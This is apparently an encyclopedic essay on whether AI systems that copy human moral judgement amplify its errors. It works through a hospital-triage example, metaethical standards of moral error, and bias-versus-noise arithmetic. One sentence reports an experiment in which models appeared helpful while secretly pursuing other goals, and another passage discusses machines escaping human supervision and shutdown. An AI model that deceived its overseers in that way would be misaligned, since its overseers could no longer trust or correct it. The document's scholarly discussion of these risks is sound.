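# Does copying human moral judgement into faster, larger-scale systems amplify its errors?

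## The argument and what it means to copy moral judgement

Copying moral judgement, in artificial intelligence, means building a system that matches people's verdicts on whether an act, a person or a policy is right or wrong, or better or worse than another. People make moral mistakes and disagree about which verdicts are mistaken. A system that copies their verdicts may reproduce both the errors and the disagreements, faster and in more places than any person could. Some philosophers and computer scientists conclude that engineers should look for a better model than human judgement.

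Suppose a hospital has twelve intensive-care beds and, in most winter weeks, more than twelve patients who need one. It has ten years of files recording patients' age, diagnosis, test results and next of kin, and whether the doctors gave them a bed. The hospital trains a computer system on those files until the system's recommendations closely match the doctors' decisions, then uses it on every ward. The company that owns the hospital likes the result and installs the same system in its fifty-nine other hospitals. The hospital used its doctors' past decisions because they were the data it had, and nobody judged that one group of doctors' decisions should be the moral standard for sixty hospitals.

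The case is invented, but the Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold use a similar one. They think a machine might allocate health care "much more fairly and efficiently than humans can manage" if people specify its goals correctly. Errors in such a job would be hard to catch, for a reason given in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018). If a system only recommends patients for one cancer treatment, the hospital can score it by counting deaths and illness from untreated tumours and from needless treatment. A system that manages all of a hospital's treatment decisions must also decide which groups of patients come first, and the hospital can't tell whether that decision is right by counting deaths.

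### Machine ethics, and how a system learns a verdict

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build "ethical machines". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* classes it as ethics for AI systems themselves, separate from the ethics of AI as a tool that people make and use. Cave and colleagues distinguish two aims within the term "ethical machine". An ethically aligned machine behaves acceptably, as a cash machine does if it defrauds nobody. A machine with ethical reasoning processes information to solve moral problems, which doesn't require consciousness. In one of their examples, a device estimates a patient's blood sugar from video and offers insulin at a fixed threshold, which is hard factually but trivial morally. They contrast this with a care robot that faces a hard moral problem because it must work out when a patient's health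 outweighs her right to refuse medicine.

Researchers have two broad ways to build ethics into a machine. In the top-down approach, they give it a general principle, and the machine derives what the principle implies in each case. Choosing that principle is difficult. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, found proposals ranging from the Golden Rule to Kant's categorical imperative and utilitarianism, with little agreement among them. Researchers can also work bottom-up, giving the machine examples from which it infers the principle. Copying human moral judgement is a bottom-up method, and much of its appeal is that engineers seem able to build a moral machine without first settling moral philosophy.

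The simplest method uses labelled examples, each pairing a description of a case with a person's verdict on it. The program predicts a verdict, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the label and adjusts the program's internal numbers to bring the next prediction closer. This repeats over the whole collection. The care robot learned its rule this way. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, examine the same idea applied to language, where a "morality model" accepts any text and returns a moral verdict.

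Recorded choices are cheaper because nobody has to label anything. The training procedure treats whatever people did as the right answer. The hospital uses this method. One weakness is that a decision a doctor took in ten seconds at four in the morning looks the same in the file as one that three consultants argued over for an hour.

Then there is preference training, which developers use on large language models. These are systems that developers first train to predict text and then usually train further to answer as an assistant. The text already contains a great deal of moral talk, so the model picks up moral verdicts before anyone tries to teach it any. In preference training, a rater (a person, or another program) compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In a common version, a second program learns to give every answer a score *r*, such that the probability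 of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88 per cent. Further training then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. A rater may pick an answer only because it is clearer or politer, but the training also rewards the moral verdict it contains. People do ask these models moral questions. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) built a set of simulated requests to judge who was in the wrong in a social conflict, and studied how four widely used models answered.

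### What people do, what they say, and how they change their minds

"Human moral judgement" could mean at least three things that a machine might copy, and in the hospital they come apart.

One thing a system could copy is what the doctors do. Suppose that patients with a relative at the bedside got the last bed more often than equally sick patients who were alone. No doctor intended this, but a relative asks questions, so the doctor comes back to check and keeps thinking about the case. A system that learns from the files will pick up the pattern if they contain something that correlates with a relative being present. A next-of-kin telephone number may be enough.

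Another option is to copy what the doctors say is right. On a questionnaire, the same doctors say that a relative's presence should not count and that the bed should go to whoever will benefit most. A system that learns from their answers ignores whether a relative is present, but it also copies any errors in the stated rule. If "benefit" means years of life, a woman of seventy-five loses every close case to a man of thirty. The doctors may never have noticed that their rule implies this, or that they do not follow it.

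Finally, a system could copy how the doctors reason and revise their judgements. If they are shown the pattern in the files, some will want to remove the next-of-kin box from the triage form. Another may object that having family at home predicts recovery after discharge, so the box carries medical information. They argue, and the rule changes. Neither the files nor the questionnaire contains this process. To copy it, a system would have to find conflicts between practice and principle, weigh objections and change its own verdicts, and it would sometimes reach verdicts that no doctor has ever given. It would then no longer be a copy in the ordinary sense, and would have moved towards idealised judgement, which is what people would judge if they were better informed, more consistent and less partial.

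Shulman and colleagues add that people lack introspective access to the causes of their own moral intuitions, which is a reason to distrust the questionnaire. A doctor can sincerely report her reasons and still be wrong about what caused her judgement.

There is also a logical objection to treating either the files or the questionnaire as a moral authority. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) distinguishes what people actually value, which an observer can study, from values in a sense that observation alone cannot establish. Inferring the second from the first commits the naturalistic fallacy, the step from "is" to "ought". *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raises the same objection to "mimetic" alignment and prefers "anchored" alignment, which ties the machine to normative concepts. The objection is sound against anyone who thinks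 that the doctors' decisions *make* a verdict right. It does less damage to a hospital that claims only that its doctors are usually right and so their decisions are decent evidence, though the hospital must still explain how it knows they are usually right.

Someone who objects to copying human moral behaviour can still support copying a human process of moral reasoning. The philosopher Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, warns against machines that learn ethics from human behaviour, but recommends modelling them on a process in which people imagine possible pasts and futures and negotiate with one another over what a moral principle requires. He expects machines to carry out that process more reliably than people do, and to make better choices by people's own standards.

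### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Human moral judgement contains errors.
2. A system that copies human moral judgement inherits those errors.
3. Speed, memory, knowledge and large numbers of copies amplify the inherited errors.
4. The system inherits human moral disagreement too, and the stakes of that disagreement rise.
5. So engineers should not model machines on human moral judgement as it stands.

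The claim that people make moral errors is partly philosophical, because psychologists can count errors only against a standard, such as moral truth, consistency, or what the judge would accept after informed reflection. The doctors who favoured accompanied patients failed to meet their own standard, so that example needs no moral theory, but many others will.

The errors need not come from bad values either. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) treats moral reasoning as a computation with a limited budget, split between breadth and depth. Breadth is the number of affected parties and interactions between them that the reasoner keeps distinct, and depth is the number of steps ahead it follows the consequences. In the paper's worked example, a moderator decides how to intervene in a small network of two extremists, two moderates and a user who connects them. The moderator knows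 exactly how the network behaves and what counts as welfare, yet looking a few steps ahead favours an aggressive intervention, while looking further favours a targeted one. A tired doctor with six minutes is in a similar position. Kanwal and colleagues therefore warn that direct imitation risks reproducing human limits in a machine that need not share them. Their model is formal, and how much real moral error it explains remains an open question.

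Whether a copy inherits the errors is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one error to the next. The basic mechanism, according to Cave and colleagues, is that imperfect training examples can lead a machine to infer unacceptable principles. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) makes the broader claim that systems which learn from data inherit bias, prejudice and deception, traits that generations of humans have failed to shed. Its example is an experiment in which some models appeared helpful while secretly pursuing other goals. The experiment is evidence of deception in models, but it does not settle whether they inherited it from people.

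The inheritance claim also conflicts with an old hope of the field, that artificial moral agents would reason about morality better than humans do. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) lists this among the usual reasons for building them. The hope rests partly on the idea that a machine would be free of human bias, self-interest and sloppiness, but there is no obvious reason to expect that of a machine that learned its ethics from biased and self-interested people.

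Whether copying amplifies errors is mostly an empirical question, with some arithmetic. The worry about disagreement is partly empirical and partly philosophical. Observation can show whether a copy reproduces the spread of human opinion or settles on one side, but whether settling on one side is bad depends on whether the dispute has a right answer. The worry also applies when nobody is in error. For example, two of the hospital's doctors differ over how much age should count, and for years a patient's chances have depended on who was on shift. The system replaces that variation with one recommendation for all sixty hospitals.

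The conclusion is a claim about what engineers ought to do, and it doesn't follow from the other four claims without a comparison between copying and the alternatives. If the doctors themselves do worse than their copy, or if every other design does worse, the hospital could accept all four claims and still copy the doctors' judgement. The known alternative designs are based on a moral theory or on some idealised version of human judgement (Muehlhauser, for example, recommends "ideal preference" theories of value), and they have errors of their own.

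### Three ways to amplify an error

"Amplify" hides a further ambiguity, and much loose argument comes from sliding between its senses.

- **Exaggeration**: the copy makes an error more often, or more strongly, than the people did. The doctors favoured the accompanied patient in six close cases out of ten, and the system does so in nine.
- **Multiplication**: an error of unchanged rate spreads over many more decisions. One wrong decision in fifty means 20 a year in a hospital that makes 1,000 of them, and 1,200 a year across sixty such hospitals.
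- **Entrenchment**: an error becomes harder to notice or reverse because people and machines learn it from each other. New doctors learn triage by watching the system, and their decisions become training data for its next version.

Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. A researcher can test for exaggeration in an afternoon by giving the same cases to the doctors and the system, but testing for entrenchment takes years of observing both. Showing multiplication hardly takes an experiment, but it does require a baseline error rate. If doctors in the other fifty-nine hospitals were already wrong in one case out of fifty, the system has not increased the total number of wrong decisions. It has replaced many different local mistakes with the same mistake everywhere, which may be worse, but for reasons other than the number of errors.

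Writers have often meant different things by amplification. Cave and colleagues describe multiplication when they say that minor but systematic mistakes, for instance in a large manufacturer's autonomous cars, could add up to very serious problems worldwide. They add that societies have learned to predict and manage human mistakes, while machines can fail in unfamiliar ways. Arvan describes something closer to exaggeration. He thinks future machines that learn from human behaviour will probably produce "magnified versions" of human failures such as theft and murder, because they will think and predict better than people. Ayad and Mitra point to a possible route to entrenchment. They found that when models answer requests for a moral ruling, their answers reinforce the user's treatment of the model as if it were human. This could increase misplaced trust, though that trust may not change anyone's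 moral views.

### Where the argument came from

The concern about power comes from Shulman and colleagues. They borrowed a distinction between a situation-action machine, which has rules for responding to particular stimuli, and a choice machine, which has explicit goals and picks whatever action best serves them. The hospital's system is a situation-action machine. Such machines are rigid, and they can seem safe partly because of the conditions they operate in. Shulman and colleagues listed four such conditions that machine ethicists had taken for granted: the machine cannot alter its own design, people are more powerful than it is, its makers can test it in conditions close to those of real use, and they develop it in small steps under human supervision. The hospital meets all four. A consultant can overrule the system, a trial ward resembles a real ward, and the manager can switch the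 system off.

Without these four, as might happen with a machine far more capable than people, nothing would contain a flaw that supervision used to keep in check. Software is also easy to copy, so one such machine could soon become billions. But the remedy Shulman and colleagues proposed in their 2009 paper is a choice machine whose values "fully reflect those of humanity". They were worried about machines that fail to share human values, and they did not argue that copying magnifies human error. Taken literally, their remedy would carry any errors in those values into a machine that nobody could correct. They therefore give a reason to think the stakes rise, but they do not examine how good the human values are in the first place.

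Brundage (2014), in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, argued that machine ethics may make good behaviour more likely in some situations but cannot guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. He also argued that even a full technical solution would not be enough to secure good social outcomes. These objections apply to copying human moral judgement and about equally to any alternative.

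Price and Vold argue that the flaws in human moral judgement are a safety problem. Powerful machines need goals that fit human values, yet people do badly by the standards they would want the machines to meet. They ignore the suffering of strangers and favour their own tribe. A superintelligent machine that did no better would be "amplifying the dark sides of our own fallible natures". People could not trust even their own tribe's machine if they had taught it that some suffering does not matter. Safety therefore requires machines that are "ethically as well as cognitively superhuman".

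The weak point is the next step, where Price and Vold think that such machines will "luckily" have the intelligence to find the moral high ground. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, a set of nine studies of how people perceive AI, treats the inference from intelligence to morality as an apparent misconception. It cites the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a more intelligent agent need not be more moral. However, Price and Vold do not rely on intelligence alone. They also see a "getting started" problem: people have to tell the machine what to look for while being "confused and conflicted about the ideals ourselves". For example, a hospital board that wanted a system better than its doctors would have to define "better", probably by asking those doctors.

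## What counts as a moral error

A hospital board needs a standard for judging its doctors' decisions before it can say that they make moral mistakes. Suppose the hospital's records show that when two equally sick patients needed the last intensive-care bed, the younger one nearly always got it. The records alone can't show whether that was a mistake. Philosophers offer three main kinds of standard, and the same records can contain thousands of errors by one standard and none by another.

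### Three standards

Realists think that at least some moral truths hold whatever anybody thinks or feels about them. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) defines realism this way for value in general, which includes morality. Street uses Hitler as an example. He would not have been depraved if he had valued peace instead of genocide. But given what he did value, realists hold that he was depraved whatever stance he or anyone else takes on the matter, now or after long reflection. So a realist can say that every doctor, patient and voter in a country is wrong about how much age should count, although nobody can look up the right answer.

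Constructivists tie moral truth to what people would accept after reflection. In the version Street describes, a person has a reason to do something if her judgement that she has that reason would survive in reflective equilibrium, the state she would reach by testing her judgements against one another and against the facts until they fit. Street gives the example of a man who thinks he has a reason to treat people worse if they belong to an out-group. If he would drop that thought on reflection, he is already mistaken, even if he has never doubted it.

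Ideal-observer theories are closely related, but they replace the judge's own reflection with the approval of an imagined observer who knows all the relevant facts and has no stake in the outcome. The philosopher Railton gives a full-information account of what is good for a person. In Street's summary, Ann's good is roughly whatever she would want herself to want if she knew everything relevant. A smoker who thinks cigarettes are harmless can easily be wrong about her own good by that test.

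Both approaches have difficulty when careful reflection leads people to different conclusions. One doctor may decide to save the most years of life, and another to give every patient an equal chance. If both have the facts right and their views are internally consistent, a constructivist of the kind Street describes can't say that either is in error, while a realist can say that at least one of them is.

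Relativists judge moral errors by the norms of a culture. A doctor who sells a hospital bed errs by the norms of her profession and her country. A whole society can misapply its norms, or hold norms that conflict, but it cannot be wrong about its basic ones. This has the awkward result that the first abolitionist in a slaveholding society is mistaken until enough people agree with him. Relativism is also the standard most favourable to copying, because a system that accurately reproduces a culture's norms makes no basic moral errors when used in that culture, though it may make them if it is sold in countries with different norms.

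### If there are no moral truths

The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that people who call an act wrong are trying to state an objective fact, and that all such claims are false because there are no objective moral facts. This view is called error theory. He argued that persistent moral disagreement is better explained if people invent moral values than if they discover them. He also argued that objective moral facts would be unlike anything else in the world, and that nobody can say how people would detect them.

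If there are no moral facts, all human moral judgement is in error, but the version of the argument that relies on this kind of error fails. "Slavery is wrong" and "slavery is permissible" would both be mistaken, so a system that copied the first would be no closer to the truth than one that copied the second. Amplifying either judgement would make nothing worse by that measure.

Expressivists think a moral verdict expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. On this view, a verdict can't be false in the way a blood-sugar reading can. But the attitude can rest on bad information, conflict with the speaker's other attitudes, or be one she would give up if she thought about it. Expressivists such as Blackburn and Gibbard have also tried to show how people can go on calling moral claims true and false without moral facts to back them.

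So even if there are no moral truths, people can still make moral errors in a narrower sense, by falling short of their own standards. The doctors who favoured accompanied patients did this whether or not Mackie was right. But if he was right, the standard people settle on after full reflection could not itself be wrong.

### Celestial and Organic views

In *Raising good robots*, the philosopher Rini sorts moral theories by what they consider the source of morality. In "Celestial" theories, morality is independent of human nature and applies to anything that can make choices. She counts Plato, Kant and Sidgwick as Celestials. Kant held that the rule against lying binds every rational being, and Sidgwick, a utilitarian, wanted people to justify their actions "from the point of view of the universe". In "Organic" theories, morality comes from the nature of particular creatures, so creatures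 with a different nature might have a different morality. She places Aristotle, Hume, Darwin and Bernard Williams in this group.

Rini's Organic philosopher starts from human biology and culture but has to reflect on them, remove inconsistencies and be able to justify the result to other people, so Organic views aren't simple relativism. A heritage that values men above women without any plausible justification fails that test. The contrast between Celestial and Organic views only partly matches the one between realists and constructivists, because a constructivist who expected all rational beings to agree after reflection would be a Celestial.

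In Rini's test case, a driverless public car is taking your two children to school with no adult on board. Three children you don't know appear ahead, and the road is too slippery for the car to stop. It can hit the three children or swerve into a flooded ditch, where your two will almost certainly drown.

You would not want the car to swerve into the ditch and kill your two children, even to save three other people. On the Celestial view, as Rini presents it, that preference is a flaw left by evolution. Your attachment to your own children is logically arbitrary, and the car should swerve because two deaths are less bad than three. She cites the utilitarian Peter Singer, who argues that objectively no child matters more than another. Singer accepts that governments should let parents favour their own children, because people who tried to care for all children equally would do it badly and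 overlook some. That reason does not apply to a car, so on the Celestial view, makers who trained it on what parents say they want would be copying an error. Rini's general rule for Celestials is that people should give machines human morality only if humans are already doing a good enough job of finding the universal one.

Counting lives, however, comes from Sidgwick's utilitarianism, which is only one Celestial view. Kant is also a Celestial, and a follower of his might hold that a car may not steer its passengers to their deaths to save any number of other people. So people can agree that morality is universal and still disagree about what the car should do.

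Rini works through the case only on the Celestial view, but her account of Organic reasoning lets us extend it. An Organic philosopher starts by treating parental love as part of a good human life rather than as a malfunction, so a mother at the wheel who could not bring herself to drown her own children may have made no mistake. But the three children on the road have parents too, and "these two are mine" does not justify the choice to them, since they could say the same. Everyone might accept a rule that every car protects its own passengers if families would otherwise refuse to use the cars. They might instead accept a rule that minimises deaths, because every family's children are sometimes in a car and sometimes on the road.

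A moral verdict can be sound when a person gives it and mistaken when a machine repeats it. Whatever reasons a parent has for partiality come from being a parent, and a public vehicle does not acquire them by learning from parents' answers. So an Organic philosopher could agree with Singer that the car should swerve while denying that the parents were wrong.

### Errors that almost everyone grants, and others

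Much of the time nobody needs to choose between these theories, because they condemn the same mistakes.

The clearest cases of moral error are verdicts that rest on false factual beliefs. Suppose a doctor refuses intensive care to everyone over eighty because she believes none of them survive it, when a third do. A realist, a constructivist and a relativist can all call that a mistake. So could an error theorist like Mackie, because the false belief is about survival. People often change such verdicts as soon as they see the correct figures.

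Another sign of moral error is a verdict that changes with the wording alone. Greene's *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* describes an experiment by the psychologists Wheatley and Haidt, in which hypnotised volunteers were told that they would feel a pang of disgust on reading a particular word, "often" for some and "take" for others, and that they would forget the suggestion. They then judged short stories containing one of the two words, and gave harsher moral verdicts when the story contained their own trigger word. One story described the innocent behaviour of a student council representative who "often picks" topics of broad interest for discussion. Many of those with the matching word still found it somewhat wrong, and one explained, "It just seems like he's up to something." No moral theory gives weight to the word "often". In more ordinary cases, two descriptions may carry different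 information, and then a change of verdict can be reasonable. When two verdicts on the same case conflict, we can tell that something is wrong, but not which verdict to keep.

Metaethical theories agree less about whether partiality is an error. A constructivist can fault partiality that the judge would reject on reflection, but much partiality survives reflection, as the parents in Rini's case would say of theirs. A judge who knowingly favours her own tribe, and approves of doing so after careful thought, is in error only if there is a standard beyond her own values, such as a realist's moral facts or an observer who is impartial by definition.

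The most disputed class consists of values that a whole society shares. Many past societies accepted slavery, even though they had thoughtful members. Aristotle, the founder of Rini's Organic tradition, argued that some human beings are slaves by nature. Almost everyone now regards this as a terrible mistake, but the theories differ on whether it counts as one. A realist can easily call it a mistake. A relativist can say only that present norms condemn what earlier ones allowed. A constructivist has to argue that slaveholders would have given slavery up on reflection. This argument has considerable support, because slaveholders believed falsehoods about the people they enslaved and rarely had to justify themselves to them. Still, a slaveholder could have accurate beliefs and consistent values, and a constructivist who ties each person's reasons to that person's own values would struggle to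 identify his mistake.

Past acceptance of slavery is also the main evidence that people today are wrong about something. If intelligent and conscientious people could miss an error that large, it would be surprising if the present generation had made none. This inference is strong, but it doesn't identify the errors. It also won't persuade someone who thinks that opinion merely changed, because it assumes that the abolitionists were right. Anyone who accepts it should worry about copying human judgement, because a system that learned from majority opinion in a slaveholding society would have learned that slavery was acceptable, and might have helped that view persist.

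### Street's argument from evolution

Some philosophers have tried to find many moral errors at once by looking at where moral beliefs come from. In a debunking argument, they explain why people would hold a belief whether or not it was true, and conclude that people's holding the belief is poor evidence that it is true. Street's argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
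2. Realists must say either that this influence had no relation to the independent truths about value, or that it had one.
3. If it had no relation to them, human value judgements are probably mostly false, since only luck could have brought them into line with the truth.
4. If it had a relation, then selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths, and this is a poor scientific explanation.
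5. So realists face either sweeping scepticism or bad science.

Street argues that natural selection influenced moral judgement, citing judgements that people make in nearly every culture: that one's own survival is worth promoting, that one's children come before strangers, and that favours should be returned. People could in principle have thought the reverse, but a creature that took kinship as a reason to do harm would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees, too, seem to feel some pull towards helping those who have fed or groomed them. Street thinks that selection shaped older, wordless tendencies, which then shaped people's moral beliefs, and that people do not inherit the beliefs fully formed. If humans had evolved more like lions, whose males kill cubs that are not their own, their considered morality would probably look different as well. She calls the evolutionary details speculative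 but trusts the general outline.

Some realists accept that evolutionary influences on our values have no relation to moral truth. Street compares them to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer. A natural reply is that people can steer by reasoning. Street answers that moral reasoning consists of testing some value judgements against others. If all of these judgements are distorted, so are the ones people would use to correct the rest.

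The other option is that evolution tracked the moral truth. An animal that fails to notice a predator may be eaten, but it is much less clear how an ancestor would have suffered from missing an independent truth about obligations. Street thinks it is simpler to say that ancestors who judged that they should care for their children did care for them, and so left more descendants. Her explanation also covers the tendency to treat out-groups worse. The tracking account has difficulty with this tendency because many people now think it was never true that out-groups should be treated worse.

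Street finds it far-fetched that people are mostly wrong, and she gives up realism to avoid that conclusion. On her view, breaking one's bones is bad because the judgement that it is bad holds up when checked against the rest of what people value. Someone who accepts her reasoning but remains a realist has to conclude that people are mostly wrong, and has no way to tell which judgements to discard.

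Critics have replied that Street's argument proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) records a common version of this objection: if the argument defeats realism about reasons for action, it also defeats realism about reasons for belief, which these critics find absurd. Street accepts this consequence, saying in a note that she thinks her argument does apply to reasons for belief. Anyone who wants an objective standard of evidence, perhaps in order to trust evolutionary biology itself, therefore has a motive to look for a flaw in her argument.

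In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a particular normative claim is true, and the other side if it is false. Either way, the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already had about moral knowledge.

Street's case also relies on moral judgement in two places. She uses the claim that out-group favouritism isn't justified as evidence against the tracking account, and she rejects as too implausible the idea that most human values are mistaken. Someone who doubted all moral beliefs could do neither. Street is entitled to both moves as an antirealist, but because her argument depends on them, it can't establish from outside morality that human moral judgement is mostly mistaken.

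### Greene's argument about intuitions

The psychologist Joshua Greene has a narrower target. His best-known evidence comes from people's responses to two stories about a runaway trolley that will kill five workmen. Most people approve of the driver hitting a switch to send the trolley down another track, where it will kill one man. But most disapprove of pushing a very large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path, even when that is the only way to save the five. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, have more trouble seeing a moral difference between the two cases than deontologists, who believe in rights and duties that can hold even against a better outcome.

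Greene hypothesises that deontological judgements come mainly from quick emotional responses, and consequentialist ones from slower, more neutral reasoning. He thinks these emotions evolved as efficient responses to recurring social problems, and that people then invent justifications for them. One of his examples is a patient whose brain hemispheres could not communicate. The right hemisphere saw a snow scene, and the patient's left hand chose a picture of a shovel. The left hemisphere, which controls speech, had seen only a chicken claw, and the patient explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. In Greene's view, talk of the stranger's rights is a similarly invented explanation for a feeling of alarm, and deontology is "a kind of moral confabulation".

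Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, used this psychology to argue for certain forms of consequentialism. With the help of the reconstruction by Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, the argument can take this form:

1. Automatic emotional responses are reliable only where genes, culture or personal experience have prepared them for the problem.
2. So people facing unfamiliar problems should trust conscious reasoning more than automatic emotion.
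3. Conscious reasoning produces consequentialist judgements, and automatic emotion produces deontological ones.
4. So, on unfamiliar problems, people should trust consequentialist judgements more.

Running sixty hospitals' triage through one computer system is a very unfamiliar moral problem. If Greene is right that moral intuitions are unreliable on unfamiliar problems, a system that learns people's reluctance to sacrifice one patient for several has probably learned an error.

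The evidence for the psychological premise is mixed. In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, Berker (2009) reports that five professional moral philosophers sorted the dilemmas from Greene's first brain-imaging study. Greene's team had called some dilemmas "personal" because they involve direct bodily harm, as the footbridge case does, and the rest "impersonal". A majority of the philosophers found a deontological option set against a consequentialist one in only 5 of the 19 personal dilemmas and 10 of the 22 impersonal ones. In a later study by Greene's team, a distracting mental task slowed people's consequentialist answers but did not make them rarer, although the hypothesis would predict that it should. Berker still allows that something like the hypothesis may be true.

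Berker mainly objects to what Greene and Singer infer from the brain scans. An emotional response may be a good way of noticing what matters, so being emotional doesn't make it unreliable. Calling it a crude shortcut doesn't discredit it either. Psychologists can show that a shortcut in probability goes wrong because they know the right answer, but in morality the right answer is what people are arguing about. Evolution presumably shaped consequentialist intuitions too. Berker grants that there are better arguments than these, but he thinks they depend on a judgement about which features of a case matter morally. For instance, the claim that it makes no difference whether the killer touches the victim is a moral intuition, and the brain scans provide no evidence for it.

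Greene's idea of an unfamiliar problem, which Dale criticises, is hard to apply. To know that a problem is unfamiliar in Greene's sense, we have to know that the experience behind an intuition was inadequate, and with most intuitions nobody knows what that experience was. Greene suggests treating disagreement as a sign of unfamiliarity. If two people agree on the facts but their intuitions conflict, at least one intuition is misfiring, and if they can't tell which, both people should be suspicious of their intuitions. But people who reason slowly and carefully also disagree, so by the same test they should be suspicious of their reasoning.

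Railton has criticised Greene for portraying moral intuition too negatively. In his reply, Greene (2017) asks whether all judgements ultimately rest on intuition. Consequentialism seems to, since it needs at least the intuition that everyone's welfare counts. An argument like Greene's can therefore reduce confidence in some intuitions only by relying on others.

### Omission bias

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. Calling this a bias implies that the difference in judgement is unjustified, but philosophers have long disputed whether it is.

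For example, the hospital's doctors often refuse a bed to a patient with poor prospects when someone else would benefit more, but they almost never take a bed away from a patient with equally poor prospects for the same reason. In both cases, one person dies for lack of a bed and another lives. A system that learns from the hospital's files will learn never to take a bed from one patient to give it to another.

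If only outcomes matter, the doctors are letting people die because of a morally irrelevant distinction, and the system will do the same. A consequentialist might still defend the practice because patients who feared losing their beds would avoid the hospital. In that case the system has copied a good rule, whatever the doctors' reasons were. Many deontologists would say the doctors made no error, because removing a patient from treatment wrongs him in a way that declining to admit him does not. On their view, a system designed to ignore the distinction would commit that wrong in every hospital the company owns. A relativist would consult the law and the norms of the profession. A constructivist would ask the doctors to compare the two cases, and might find that some gave up the distinction and others defended it more firmly than before.

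Specialists have not settled the matter either. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the trolley problem its name, came to think that the driver may turn the trolley towards the one man but that a bystander at the switch may not, as Berker notes. The same numbers of lives are at stake in both cases, but on a natural reading the driver will kill somebody whatever he does, while a bystander who does nothing only lets people die. A bystander who leaves the switch alone is therefore biased if the consequentialists are right, but has acted correctly if Thomson is. Researchers who find that a language model favours inaction more than people do likewise need a moral premise to call that difference a larger error.

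### Giving animals little weight

Most people treat killing a human as far more serious than killing an animal, and give little thought to how the animals they eat have lived. Street lists the first attitude among those that natural selection explains well. By her argument, this is a problem for a realist who thinks human lives matter more as an independent fact, but not for someone who thinks value depends on what people care about.

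A utilitarian who counts equal suffering equally, whoever feels it, considers the usual practice of giving animals' suffering less weight an enormous error, and the best candidate for a practice that later generations will regard as people now regard slavery. According to Rini, Kant held that animals act from instinct and are not rational agents, and that people owe duties directly only to rational beings. A Kantian who accepts this can condemn cruelty to animals for other reasons, but doesn't consider giving animals less weight a mistake in itself. A relativist doesn't consider it a mistake in any culture that accepts it.

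For constructivists, whether a moral judgement is an error depends on what else the judge believes. Suppose a woman thinks pain is bad because of how it feels. She would call the police if a neighbour kept a dog in a crate too small to turn round in, but she does not object to keeping a pig that way. Unless she can name a relevant difference between the animals, she has an inconsistency to fix. She could fix it by caring more about the pig or less about the dog, and consistency alone does not determine which she should do.

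A company that trains a system on ordinary people's verdicts about farming will reproduce the lower weight those people give to animals' interests. If the company adjusts the data to remove this discount, a utilitarian will say it has corrected an error, while a Kantian will say it has introduced one.

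## What imitation keeps and what it removes

A system that copies the hospital's doctors will inherit some of their errors and lose others, depending mostly on whether an error is in the same direction each time. To see why, suppose the doctors give every patient a priority score from 0 to 100, and assume for now that each patient has a correct score.

### Bias and noise

A doctor's error on one patient is her score minus the correct one. Call the steady part of it *b*, the bias: perhaps she scores everyone 2 points too high, week in, week out. The rest, *e*, is noise, which is positive on some occasions and negative on others and averages zero. Her squared error on a patient is (b + e)², or b² + 2be + e². Over many patients the middle term averages out to zero because *e* does, which leaves

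mean squared error = b² + σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise and σ is roughly the size of a typical swing.

Suppose a group of doctors scores patients with a bias of 2 and noise of 4, so their mean squared error is 2² + 4² = 20. A system that gives each patient the average of 100 such scores keeps the whole bias, but if the scores vary independently, it divides the noise variance by 100. Its error is 4 + 0.16 = 4.16. A second group with a bias of 4 and noise of 2 also has an error of 20, but a system that copies it the same way has an error of 16 + 0.04 = 16.04. Copying removes about four fifths of the first group's error and only about one fifth of the second's. A hospital that knew only the total error couldn't tell which reduction to expect.

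Hospitals don't ask 100 doctors to score the same patient, but a system can get a similar effect by fitting a formula to scores for many different patients. If the formula has *k* weights and the hospital fits them to *M* past scores, the noise variance left in its recommendations is about σ²k/M on average. With ten weights and 1,000 scores, the noise variance in the first group's copy is 16 × 10 / 1,000, which is 0.16 again. This assumes that the formula can express how the doctors weigh a case and is too simple to memorise individual files. A very flexible system can memorise the noise too.

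*Noise*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, divides noise further into three kinds, according to a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books. Level noise comes from some judges being harsher overall than others. Stable pattern noise comes from judges weighing the features of a case differently, and occasion noise comes from mood, weather and other things that change from day to day. So what a copy removes depends on whom it copies. A copy of one doctor removes her occasion noise but keeps her harshness and her way of weighing cases, which become biases in the copy. A copy of forty doctors also removes most of these individual differences, which count as noise across the group, and keeps only what the doctors have in common.

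A system averages out only the variation that it cannot predict from its data. If doctors are stricter at four in the morning because they are tired, and the files record the hour of admission, the system can learn to be stricter at that hour too. Including the timestamp would then turn the doctors' occasion noise into bias in the system.

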